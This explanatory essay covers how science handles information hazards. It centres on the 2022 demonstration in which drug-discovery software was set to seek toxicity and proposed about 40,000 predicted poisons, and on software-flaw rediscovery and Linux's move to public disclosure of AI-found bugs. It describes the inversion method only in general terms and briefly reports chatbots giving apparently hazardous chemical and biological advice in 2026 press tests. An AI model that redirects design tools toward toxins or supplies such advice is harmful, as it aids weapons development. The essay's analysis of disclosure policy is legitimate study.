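# Publishing Hazardous Findings When AI Search Makes Them Easy to Reach

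## What is an information hazard, and how did science handle dangerous findings before AI search?

An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. Scientists face this risk when well-intentioned research on a disease, a chemical or a piece of software produces a finding that someone could use to cause harm. They have usually handled it through publication norms, which are shared expectations about what researchers release, to whom and when. In most fields, the norm is to publish nearly everything and only rarely withhold all or part of a finding from the public, either temporarily or permanently.

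That norm developed when dangerous findings were uncommon and came from a few specialists. Programs can now sort through huge numbers of candidate molecules or designs at little cost, and in 2022 a drug-discovery team showed that such a program could also propose toxic molecules. Researchers, journals and governments now have to work out what withholding a finding still achieves when other people can run a similar search.

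### Ideas, details and attention

The standard definition of an information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm directly or enables someone to cause harm. The definition excludes false information, however harmful, but covers unpublished results, because someone may still publish or steal them. The paper catalogues the ways knowledge can hurt people without assessing how common or serious they are, so it doesn't settle any policy questions. Staff of the Meselson Center, the biosecurity group at the research institute RAND, adopted the definition almost word for word in their *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025).

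The catalogue has more than thirty entries, some as mild as learning the end of a film too early. Arguments about publication mostly concern data hazards, idea hazards and attention hazards. A data hazard is dangerous detail, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can be dangerous without any detail. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the detail are already public. An adversary faces what Bostrom called a "vast search task" in finding the effective ways to do harm among countless possible ones, and pointing them out shortens that search.

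These differences matter to an editor with a worrying manuscript. Cutting the methods removes the dangerous detail but leaves the idea in print. The cut may also draw attention if people notice it, since an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide something can infer that it is valuable. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two cases where attention did damage. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that such weapons were useful and began developing its own. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme.

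### Dual-use research

Dual-use research is research done for a good purpose whose results someone could also use to cause harm. Physicists applied the term "dual use" to technology with both civilian and military uses, until a 2004 US National Research Council report redefined it for biology as knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall traced that shift in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018). Both were founding members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government.

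That category is so broad that it covers nearly everything biologists do, so in 2007 the board defined a narrower one, "dual-use research of concern", as the sociologist Brian Rappert recounted in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014). The label covers work that can be "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misused to harm public health, agriculture or the environment. It successfully excluded whole fields, such as cancer research. Imperiale and Casadevall thought it much less helpful for deciding what does belong in the category, because the words "reasonably anticipated" require a judgement of risk that most scientists, reviewers and editors are not equipped to make.

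Dual-use research is an activity that can produce information hazards, but they also come from other sources. The RAND staff wrote their framework partly because their own policy research could produce hazardous information that government rules, which focus on listed pathogens and toxins, were not designed to cover.

### Results that come from software alone

A computational result comes from software alone and has not been tested in a laboratory. Policies call such work "in silico", a term that the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses interchangeably with "purely computational". Such a result is a prediction, and scientists treat it with some suspicion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, which post papers before peer review, received a run of doubtful computational papers naming supposed treatments.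 *The Story behind the Science* records that the servers' managers decided to refuse every purely in silico prediction of a COVID therapy. Scientists and clinicians generally welcomed the decision because they thought a serious researcher would have supporting laboratory work.

Virtual screening and generative models are two ways to make such predictions. In virtual screening, software predicts a property of every candidate on a list, such as whether a compound is likely to stop bacteria growing, and ranks the candidates by that prediction so that a laboratory can test only the top few. A generative model uses patterns in its training examples to propose new candidates, so it can suggest some that appear in no catalogue.

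Screening and generative design have both produced useful results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions the antibiotic halicin, which a team at MIT found by screening, and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that researchers designed with generative models of genomes. When the tools are widely available and finding a result only requires running them over many candidates, the work becomes routine search and needs no rare insight. Tomašev and colleagues expect the marginal cost of producing hypotheses to approach zero while physical testing stays slow and expensive. If that is right, hazardous computational results will be cheap to produce, and most will remain untested guesses.

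### Openness by default, with rare exceptions

The American rule for research results dates from the Cold War. Officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring Western technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study begun in 1982 concluded that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss. The Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) therefore said that the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, agencies were to classify the research, and to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The policy offered no official option between classification and unrestricted release, and classification made little sense for a finding that had emerged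 from an open laboratory.

Biologists came under pressure to find a middle course after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. In January 2003, 32 journal editors, scientists and officials met in Washington and agreed on the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). They accepted that some information carries enough risk of terrorist use that nobody should publish it, but admitted that they could not capture it "with lists or definitions". They said an editor might occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society, in which case the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it.

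From then on, decisions about dangerous findings fell to authors, who could keep a result to themselves; to editors, who could ask for changes or refuse; and, in the hardest cases, to an advisory board that could recommend but not command. They seldom used these powers. Rappert collected the figures:

| Who reviewed | What they reviewed | What they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after the 2003 statement | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 sent for extra security review |
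| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 with dual-use potential, none rejected for it |
| Wellcome Trust (a British research funder), 2009 to early 2014 | grant applications | 2, both turned down on scientific merit |

Those rates, roughly one manuscript in 5,300 and one in 2,600, could mean either that dangerous findings were scarce or that few people were looking for them. The bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term. The figures also leave out findings that authors suppressed before submission, which nobody can count. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who destroyed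 their virus stocks after an alarming result and published nothing.

When a dispute over a dangerous finding became public, the work was usually published. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, editors and advisers ultimately chose publication in the best-known cases, including the H5N1 influenza papers of 2012. Journals typically asked for more detail on safety precautions and often ran an editorial explaining the value of the work. Imperiale and Casadevall pointed out that rejected authors had other outlets, since preprint servers post work before review and some journals will print almost anything for a fee. In its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) acknowledged that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such research, and that editors' checks are voluntary and inconsistent.

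### The case for openness

The editors' first point in 2003 was that journals have to print enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, because neither medicine nor biological defence can advance without independent verification. This openness conflicts with any attempt to control data hazards, since the details a colleague needs to check a result are often the ones a misuser would want.

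A second argument for openness is that people cannot prepare for a danger they do not know about. This may be the stronger argument because, like the case for secrecy, it also rests on security. Lewis and colleagues observe that secrecy can hamper emergency response, make it harder for well-meaning people to counter hostile ones, and raise the chance that a researcher unaware of a hazard will stumble into it. They also take seriously the view that censorship only drives worrying research underground. Bostrom, whose paper introduced the vocabulary of information hazards, thought that in many cases the best response to such a hazard is to do nothing, since ignorance has its own dangers and these are often greater.

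Restricting information also raises a problem of trust, because such policies have often served special interests. Outsiders therefore have good reason to be sceptical when insiders say that their work must stay hidden. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials who see publication as a threat because their power rests on access to secrets. Another worry is that each convenient exception weakens the habit of truthful reporting. Bostrom calls this a norm hazard, and remarks that perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness is therefore itself an information hazard.

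Credit also influences decisions to publish. Universities seldom grant tenure for papers that their authors hold back, and funders increasingly require grant-holders to make their data public. Researchers deserve recognition for what they find, but these rewards give every author a personal stake in deciding that a finding is safe to release, which is some reason to want a second opinion.

### The case for restraint

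Lewis and colleagues claim that information, more than physical material, is increasingly the main security concern in biology. Governments can lock up samples and license laboratories, but they can't control a paper in the same way once people have read it.

A paper's danger depends on what it adds. Many harmful projects require several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues compare them to a puzzle in which a piece matters less while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover matters most. Information is also more hazardous when it can make up for something a misuser lacks, such as money or skill. A fact that is useless to a lone individual may be valuable to a state. A detail that nobody can exploit today may also become exploitable once a technique gets cheaper, so an author has to consider future readers as well as present ones.

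On this view, an author who cannot tell how hazardous a result is should lean towards holding it back, at least until someone has clarified the risk, because underestimating a grave danger does far more harm than overestimating it. This argument is strong when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, but weaker when the plausible harm is modest, because delaying publication also harms people and an author can nearly always find some uncertainty to point to.

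Lewis and colleagues reject the idea of a single scale from open to secret, because either extreme can backfire. A public dispute over whether to suppress a paper may be worse than either, because it draws attention to the finding and shows hostile readers which approaches frighten experts. They advise deciding about disclosure early, before the work begins if possible, and releasing information in whatever way most favours well-meaning users over hostile ones. That might mean checking who gets access, or declining to spell out a misuse that the paper only implies.

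### The premise behind the bargain

This weighing assumes that the decision to publish makes a difference. The editors of 2003 compared the harm of publishing a paper with the benefit, and assumed that an unpublished finding would stay scarce if its few discoverers kept quiet. The only leaks they mentioned were seminars, meetings and electronic postings, most of which the authors control. They had no need to mention that a stranger might obtain the same result the following month.

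That was a reasonable assumption for most of the twentieth century. Producing a dangerous result usually took years of training and a well-equipped laboratory. The people who had both tended to read the same journals and depend on the same funders, so a shared norm could reach nearly all of them. The limits of relying on such a norm became clear in 2011, when two groups of specialists independently reached the same general conclusion about H5N1 influenza.

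Lewis and colleagues argued that the risk of sharing a hazardous finding depends on who might misuse it. If the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, easily discovered hazards can be shared widely, because such people probably know them already or soon will. If the misusers are many and unskilled, publishing even an easily rediscovered hazard is risky, because most of them could not discover it alone. Withholding a finding therefore protects people only while the other discoverers stay few or discreet and the would-be misusers cannot make the discovery themselves.

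Routine search threatens both conditions. It lets more people reach a result, including many who have never heard of the norm, and it may lower the hurdle for those who could not have cleared it without help. This raises the question of what researchers should do with a dangerous finding when their own silence no longer limits who knows about it.

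## What did the 2022 toxin-generation demonstration show, and should it have been published?

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for drugs to treat rare diseases. In 2021, its software produced thousands of candidate poisons overnight. Sean Ekins, who runs the company, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, had to decide whether to publish the result. In March 2022 they described the exercise in a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, written with Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They published the idea but withheld the molecules. Some readers thought they had given too much away, and others thought they had raised an alarm over very little.

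### The invitation and the overnight search

Spiez Laboratory helps run Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series that began in 2014. Scientists, companies and arms-control officials meet there to discuss how advances in chemistry and biology might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), the organisers choose speakers whose research could affect those treaties, and asking participants what harm their work could do has led many to rethink it. Invernizzi co-wrote that article too, so it gives the organisers' view of their own conference.

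The organizers of the 2021 meeting invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to talk about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) quotes the company's researchers as writing, "The thought had never previously struck us." Urbina told Chemistry World that they saw what to do within five minutes of starting to discuss it. Urbina took software built to avoid toxicity and set it to seek toxicity.

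In under six hours, the program generated about 40,000 candidates that passed the authors' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the software predicted they would be more toxic than one of the deadliest nerve agents ever made. Ekins had expected a few compounds similar to existing weapons, and he told Radiolab (*Bad Ideas*, 2023) that he had lost sleep over the thousands the program generated.

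The company went no further because, as Ekins explained in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, finding known weapons in the output was enough to validate the search. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, agreed. He says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that once the researchers could show a potential threat, "their obligation was not to push it any further."

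### A cheap search and an untested list

The 2022 demonstration showed that a drug-design team could use its ordinary tools to design toxins in an evening, at almost no cost. Urbina found the work indistinguishable from the company's normal search for medicines.

The demonstration is weaker evidence about what a novice could do. Ekins and Urbina told Radiolab that other people could repeat the work with basic coding knowledge, a basic laptop and free data. But they had used their own company's software, which specialists had built and which Ekins said the company had not licensed to anyone. Similar software is freely available, so the claim may well be right, but the experiment did not test it, because the person running the software designed such programs for a living.

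The exercise also did not show that any of the new molecules was a weapon. The company only predicted their toxicity. It did not make or test any of them, or check whether a chemist could make them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, rightly says that the team showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how many molecules it would then generate, "not the toxicity of the particular structures produced". The review considers this serious enough even without evidence that those molecules were toxic.

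Many readers never saw that distinction, because the word "predicted" dropped out as the story spread. Tech Brew referred to "40,000 toxic molecules" in the line beneath the headline of *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). King's College London, where Lentzos works, announced that the software had generated 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic". Ekins and Lentzos gave an interview to the Lawfare podcast that August, and Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) wrote in the programme's note, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, that the model could design thousands of new biochemical weapons in hours.

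### What the authors kept back

The team published the fact that the redirection was possible and easy, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms. They withheld the data hazard, which was the list of molecules and the details of how they had set up the search.

Ekins recalled that the authors had already been careful about detail when the journal and its reviewers asked them to redact much of what remained. The authors also had to keep the commentary specific enough to inform readers. Journal editors had foreseen this compromise in 2003, when they said that authors might have to modify a hazardous paper. But reviewers saw material that readers did not, so outside chemists who doubt the toxicity predictions cannot check them against the list.

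Ekins and his coauthors first sent the commentary to *Science*, which rejected it early. *Nature Machine Intelligence* then put it through several rounds of comments over many months. By Ekins's account, the journal published it prematurely, without the embargo and release date they needed to prepare for the press, and they learned it was out when blogs began to discuss it. To make up for the mistake, the journal made the commentary free to read for a month, which must have widened its audience. Ekins thought it also drew more attention because it appeared less than two weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

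Officials from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council soon asked for a briefing. According to Radiolab, they wanted to know whether the company had secured the information. Urbina kept the list encrypted on a computer with no internet connection. The officials then asked for the data, and Ekins refused. He also refused other scientists who asked. Ekins feared that chemists who saw the list would work out which molecules were easiest to make and then make them.

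Ekins's refusal to give the US government the list of suspected chemical weapons is one of the more troubling parts of the story, though it is easy to sympathise with. He was the head of a small company and had no rule to guide his decision. If the list could have helped anyone prepare detectors or treatments, that benefit was lost. But a government is among the few bodies that could make the molecules, and Ekins could not have controlled what officials did with them.

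The decision to keep the list is also hard to reconcile with the argument in "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" that other people could easily run the same search. If they could, locking up one copy gives limited protection, and the company would have lost little by deleting it, because it could produce another overnight. If the search is harder to repeat than the paper claimed, the secrecy protects more, but the warning to the public was overstated. The two positions are partly compatible, because a ready-made list still saves a lazy or unskilled person some work, even when an expert could do without it.

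### Why they published, and what they asked for

Ekins and Urbina considered deleting everything and saying nothing. They told Radiolab that they changed their minds because they realised someone else might already have done the same thing. In that case, silence would protect nobody, but a warning might prompt someone to find a defence. They knew there was a risk that, in Urbina's words, "we could inspire instead of prevent."

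They also thought their own field needed the warning most. Urbina told Chemistry World that the team had looked for guidance on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found hardly any. Papers on new language models sometimes included more than a page on misuse, but Urbina had never seen a similar discussion in a machine-learning paper on toxicity. New data-sharing guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health did not mention the problem either. Urbina called this a blind spot and planned to discuss misuse in every future paper.

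The journal's editors seem to have accepted this reasoning, with conditions. They published the warning but removed detail, and later published a critic's response and the authors' reply.

King's College London and Scientific American list the reforms that the authors proposed:

- discussion of misuse at major scientific conferences, and statements of wider impact in applications to funders and review boards;
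- access to models through a controlled online interface, with code and data available on request, and possibly a waiting list while the provider checks who is asking;
- a hotline for reporting lapses, or anyone developing toxic molecules for purposes other than treatment;
- more ethical training at universities, especially for computing students.

They also wanted companies in the field to agree on a code of conduct. Hardly any of their proposals concern what scientists should publish. They had concluded that the hazard lay in tools and habits that were already widespread, so they mostly asked for changes to those.

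Critics doubted that such measures would work. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, the fullest early reply, argued that controlled interfaces and ethics lectures would not hinder a determined adversary with scientists and a few hundred dollars of computing time, but could obstruct the great majority who use these methods for good. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology would readily help to develop a weapon. The company's scientists had said that they were naive and that nobody had trained them to consider misuse. Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, replied that better training and good intentions would not be enough, because institutions, economics and politics shape which questions scientists ask in the first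 place. The company's story supports Evans, because its scientists already had the knowledge to see the problem and saw it in five minutes once a Swiss laboratory gave them a reason to look.

### Was the danger real?

The simplest objection is that the predictions may be wrong. Urbina conceded to Chemistry World that the list must contain false positives, but he thought there was a real possibility that it also contained something more potent than the nerve agent used for comparison.

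That reply is fair but incomplete. If only one prediction in a thousand is correct, a list of 40,000 would contain 40 genuine poisons, which is alarming, and 39,960 mistakes, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants the 40. Nobody knows the true rate, because finding it would require the laboratory work that the authors rightly refused to do. The known weapons in the output show that the search covered a relevant area, but they are little evidence of how many of the unfamiliar molecules are as toxic as predicted.

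A stronger objection is that the world already has chemical weapons, and that a lack of new designs never held anyone back. Von Csefalvay saw no need for anything deadlier than existing nerve agents and thought virtually all of the 40,000 were likely to be useless in practice. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee who writes on scientific ethics, similarly told Chemistry World that chemists have long been designing new molecules and that it is unclear whether more toxic ones would make a qualitative difference. The journal printed a reply by a critic named Blum, "No chemical killer AI (yet)", which Brackmann and colleagues summarise as arguing that anyone who wanted a chemical weapon would find the traditional ones easier than developing something new. Brackmann and colleagues added that any new substance used as a weapon would still count as a chemical weapon under the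 treaty.

The Radiolab interviews were first broadcast as *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (Nasser, 2022), a title that treats the molecules as recipes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the host that they were closer to a list of ingredients for a very elaborate cake, and that weapons scientists had often failed even when making small changes to chemicals they already had. She found the commentary "a little bit too alarmist".

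Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up developing a weapon, even if the later steps remained hard. Ekins worried that doctors and investigators would not recognise a previously unknown poison. Von Csefalvay argued that existing antidotes to nerve agents counteract the poison's effects on the body, so they should work just as well against a new nerve agent. He accepted that this was less certain for other kinds of poison.

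The critics are more convincing about the immediate threat. The demonstration made one early step easier, but that step is not what usually stops people. If the molecules are practically useless, as the critics argue, then publishing the idea did little harm, and even releasing the list might have done less than Ekins feared. Von Csefalvay's complaint was instead that alarming headlines about killer software would damage the field's reputation and bring regulation that made nobody safer. He even praised the paper's discussion of the ethics of the work.

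In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, medical researcher Chris Bassil was also wary of the headlines. Bassil pointed out that the many difficulties of turning a designed molecule into a product help explain why AI has not yielded miracle drugs, and should slow poisons too. But Bassil confined this reassurance to the near term. If software makes the later steps of drug development easier, it will make poisons easier to produce as well.

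### Did the paper advertise the idea?

Another worry is that the commentary drew the attention of people who would never have thought of this use. Ekins took this worry seriously. When he explained to Radiolab why the list had to stay secret, he said it was "bad enough" to have told the world how it was done. After publication, strangers emailed the company to ask for the molecules, though it isn't clear from the emails how many had bad motives and how many were just curious.

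The usual answer is that the paper revealed no secret. Von Csefalvay called it an example of "trivial genius", because almost anyone who had worked in computational drug design knew that a program for reducing toxicity could also increase it. Shahar Avin, of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Chemistry World that the experiment was a natural one for a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. The field's shock surprised Avin more than the result did.

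Chemists most likely had all the knowledge they needed but had never asked whether their tools could be misused. That would explain why the field was shocked by something everyone in it supposedly knew, and why a company with long experience of toxicity software had never thought of misuse. Someone who wants to make a poison starts with that question and, if competent, would presumably answer it as quickly as Ekins and Urbina did once they asked it. Well-meaning chemists have no such reason to ask, so the commentary probably taught defenders more than it taught skilled attackers, which supports the case for publishing it.

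This argument does not cover an unskilled person with a vague wish to cause harm, who might learn from a newspaper that AI offers a promising route, much as al-Qaeda seems to have learned about the promise of biological weapons from American worries about bioterrorism. For such people, the amount of press coverage matters more than the content of the commentary. The coverage was exaggerated, and it reached *The Washington Post* and *The Economist* as well as the scientific press. Nobody can measure how many people it inspired, but an unskilled person would face all the obstacles that the critics described, with less ability to overcome them.

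On this evidence, the authors were right to publish the idea and withhold the list. The idea was already within reach of the people most able to misuse it, and those who could respond had not been thinking about it. The list would have taught the public nothing more about the general problem, and it was the only part that might have saved a misuser work. The authors handled the press much less well. A prepared release that put "predicted" in its first line and explained what the company had not done would have served the same purpose with less drama.

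Precaution alone could not have settled whether to publish, because both publishing and withholding could cause harm. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), a commentary on responsibility in dual-use research, warns that too little precaution makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm, while too much constrains research through fear. It recommends stronger constraints where the risk is greater. Releasing the idea but withholding the molecules fits that advice fairly well, although the toxin researchers had to estimate the risks themselves.

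### Did the warning need a demonstration?

The authors could have given the same warning without running the search, which produced a list that had to be guarded. If any specialist could predict the result, a paragraph of reasoning would have been enough. Other researchers have taken that approach. The 2025 paper *Risks of AI scientists* describes how AI systems that carry out research could cause harm, including chemical and biological hazards. Its authors state that they "neither developed nor tested specific exploits" against existing systems. They defend publication by arguing that readers could already have identified the weaknesses from existing knowledge, and that the benefits of making them public far outweighed the risks.

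The best argument for running the search is that the researchers learned something from it. Ekins had expected a few molecules and got thousands, and the ease and scale alarmed them. A correct prediction may also fail to change what people do. Von Csefalvay says the possibility had been common knowledge for years, yet Urbina could find almost no guidance on it. The demonstration led to a White House briefing within weeks, and Lentzos told Scientific American that it could be a useful springboard for policy. A written argument alone would probably not have drawn that response, although some of the attention came from the misleading headlines and the war.

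Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought that the experiment had not answered the practical question of whether such software could lead to a weapon. Answering it would require making and testing the molecules, which would be far more dangerous and plainly wrong for a drug company to attempt. A demonstration that stops at a responsible point will therefore always leave sceptics unconvinced on the question that matters most to them. It can establish that a search is easy, but the rest of the case has to come from other evidence, such as the history of weapons programmes.

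The team could also have set the software to seek an undesirable but harmless property and shown that it was just as easy to redirect. This would have supported the general claim about the tools without producing a list of suspected poisons, though it would have been less striking, and critics could have replied that toxicity was a special case. Still, the alternative shows that researchers can choose how hazardous a demonstration needs to be. Running the real search is easier to justify when nobody knows what will happen than when the outcome is predictable, as von Csefalvay and Avin thought it was. Repeating the 2022 experiment today would therefore be hard to defend, because people who need convincing that it is possible can read about the original.

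### Later warnings and demonstrations

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) answered their critics in *A teachable moment for dual-use*, a letter to the same journal in July 2022. In their podcast interview the following month, Ekins and Lentzos turned from what chemists should do to what governments should do, and argued for earlier action to regulate machine-learning software. Brackmann and colleagues, writing that September, were calmer. They accepted the demonstration as a wake-up call, but recalled that 3D printing had once caused similar fears about weapons equipment, which had not so far come true. They recommended reassessing such technologies as their capabilities become clearer.

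Urbina struggled to find any guidance in 2022, but chemists have since begun to study the problem. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* calls it the dual-use risks of predictive chemistry and considers whether withholding parts of the data could reduce them. In April 2025, the US National Academies held a workshop on the benefits and risks of publishing computational studies of biological agents, with 250 participants from government, industry and universities.

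Some later alarms have come from work that wasn't intended as a warning. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a policy paper from June 2026, reports that the AI-designed bacteriophages, a beneficial result, raised concern that others might use similar approaches on viruses with pandemic potential. Withholding a list of dangerous candidates, as Ekins did, doesn't help in such a case because the work produced no such list. When a study does produce sensitive material, there are now alternatives to keeping it on one company's computer. The material from a 2025 protein-design study, for example, is under managed access, which means it is given only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked.

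Journalists have also begun to publicise such demonstrations. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, summarised press reports from 2026 in which chatbots had given apparently hazardous biological and chemical advice, describing the answers in general terms without reproducing them. The argument that followed was much like the one in 2022. Developers replied that many of the tests had used older models, that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious requests, and that the examples did not meaningfully increase an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Experts found technical errors in one of the longest answers and cautioned that a chatbot alone does not make a complex biological weapon easy to produce.

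## How soon do others find the same thing when the search is automated?

The sooner others independently rediscover a dangerous result, the less a researcher gains by keeping it quiet. The best records of rediscovery come from software security, where developers log who reported each flaw and when. Rediscovery was already fairly common there a decade ago, and Linux maintainers now see it every day. The evidence from science is limited to a few recent cases, and people dispute whether some of those second findings were independent.

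### What makes a finding routine

A search is routine when the people running it know what they are looking for, can score candidates with little effort, can get the same tools as everyone else and can afford the computing. If any of these conditions is missing, it may be a long time before many others find the same thing.

Security researchers met all four conditions long before they had language models. A fuzzer is a program that feeds junk data to other software until something crashes. The goal is obvious, a computer can detect a crash without help, and anyone can download an open-source fuzzer. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes how the team behind Google's Chrome browser runs a collection of fuzzers called ClusterFuzz, which files bug reports automatically.

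Language models extended this kind of search to flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check, because they can read code and judge whether its logic is wrong. Searching this way is also cheap. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), AI agents audited 20 software projects, and a complete run cost between $8 and $1,185, depending on the model and how long it worked on each problem.

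The 2022 toxin search also met these conditions, but only after an invitation from a Swiss laboratory gave the researchers a goal. A publication can give all its readers such a goal at once. Without one, a result that nobody has thought to look for may take longer to find than rediscovery rates for browser flaws suggest, because thousands of people are already looking for those flaws.

### Two studies that disagreed

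An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw can keep it secret and use it for spying, or tell the developer to fix it. Secrecy is riskier for the public if criminals or foreign agencies are likely to find the flaw too. In 2017, two research groups tried to measure that likelihood and got very different results.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied "zero-days", which are flaws that the software's developer does not yet know about. A private research group, which they treated as a stand-in for a government agency, gave them data on 207 flaws and the programs it had written to exploit them between 2002 and 2016. They divided the 14 years into equal intervals and counted how many of the group's secret flaws other people had found and made public by the end of each one. Ablon's conference presentation of the study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, put the median share at 5.7%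 for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%, and flaws were expected to stay secret for an average of 6.9 years.

Herr and colleagues instead used developers' own records of 2,679 mostly serious flaws in Chrome, the Firefox browser, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it, which in practice meant before the fix came out. They found that 12.7% of the flaws had been rediscovered. The rate was 14% for Firefox and 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure is based on two duplicates. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

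| | RAND's private collection | Chrome | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 | 1,798 | 352 |
| Found by others within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Found by others within a year | 5.7% | about 10% | about 22% |

Much of the gap probably exists because the two samples contain different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from a skilled group that wanted flaws it could use, and such a group has little interest in flaws an amateur would soon report. Herr and colleagues counted every serious flaw that anyone reported, including those found by people hunting for cash rewards in the same few programs. Duplicates also seem more common among easier flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs such reward schemes, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicate reports for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level down.

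Both studies miss people who find a flaw and keep quiet, and those are the people a government would worry about most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that RAND measured how often flaws become public, which is not quite what critics of government secrecy want to know. Ablon herself called the overlap between rival private collections "a big unknown". The developers' records can also miss flaws that are found again after a fix is out, because people then have little reason to report them. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that this could leave as little as seven days to record a duplicate. The true rates were therefore probably higher than either study found.

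Other errors made the rediscovery rates too high. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues counted some duplicates that ClusterFuzz generated itself or that one person submitted twice. Removing these lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. They also doubted that every remaining pair was independent, because when a well-known researcher reports several flaws in one program, others look there too.

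They did, however, count cases in which ClusterFuzz and an outsider found the same flaw, even if both had used similar tools, because malicious people are more likely to have a tool that is widely available. Counting these cases seems right for decisions about withholding. Two people who run the same program on the same code have hardly had two separate insights, but one person's silence would not have stopped the other from finding the flaw.

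### Linux stops treating AI-found bugs as secrets

Volunteers and company engineers maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in public. They have long handled security flaws differently, through coordinated disclosure, in which a reporter privately tells the people who can fix a flaw and the public learns of it later. An earlier version of *Security bugs*, in the kernel's documentation, already allowed reporters to go straight to a public list if a flaw was trivial to discover, for example because anyone could find it by running a widely available scanner.

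By early 2026, AI had made far more flaws this easy to find. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, wrote in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced that the kernel's private security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most were correct. Every day, the maintainers also saw two people report the same bug after using the same or slightly different tools, which he said had "never happened before".

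Other projects were having the same trouble. In late April, on a public mailing list for open-source security, Jeremy Stanley admitted being "sorely tempted" to stop handling AI-found flaws under embargo, where everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it quiet until a fix is ready. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat supported the idea, writing in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw before its embargo had ended.

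On May 6, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a new rule that bugs found with ordinary AI tools should go to public lists like any others. Torvalds argued that the only reason to have a private list is to handle secret bugs. If somebody can find a bug with these tools, and without "nation-state level efforts", then other people can find it the same way, so it "IS NOT SECRET". Keeping a bug private also means that fewer people can help fix it.

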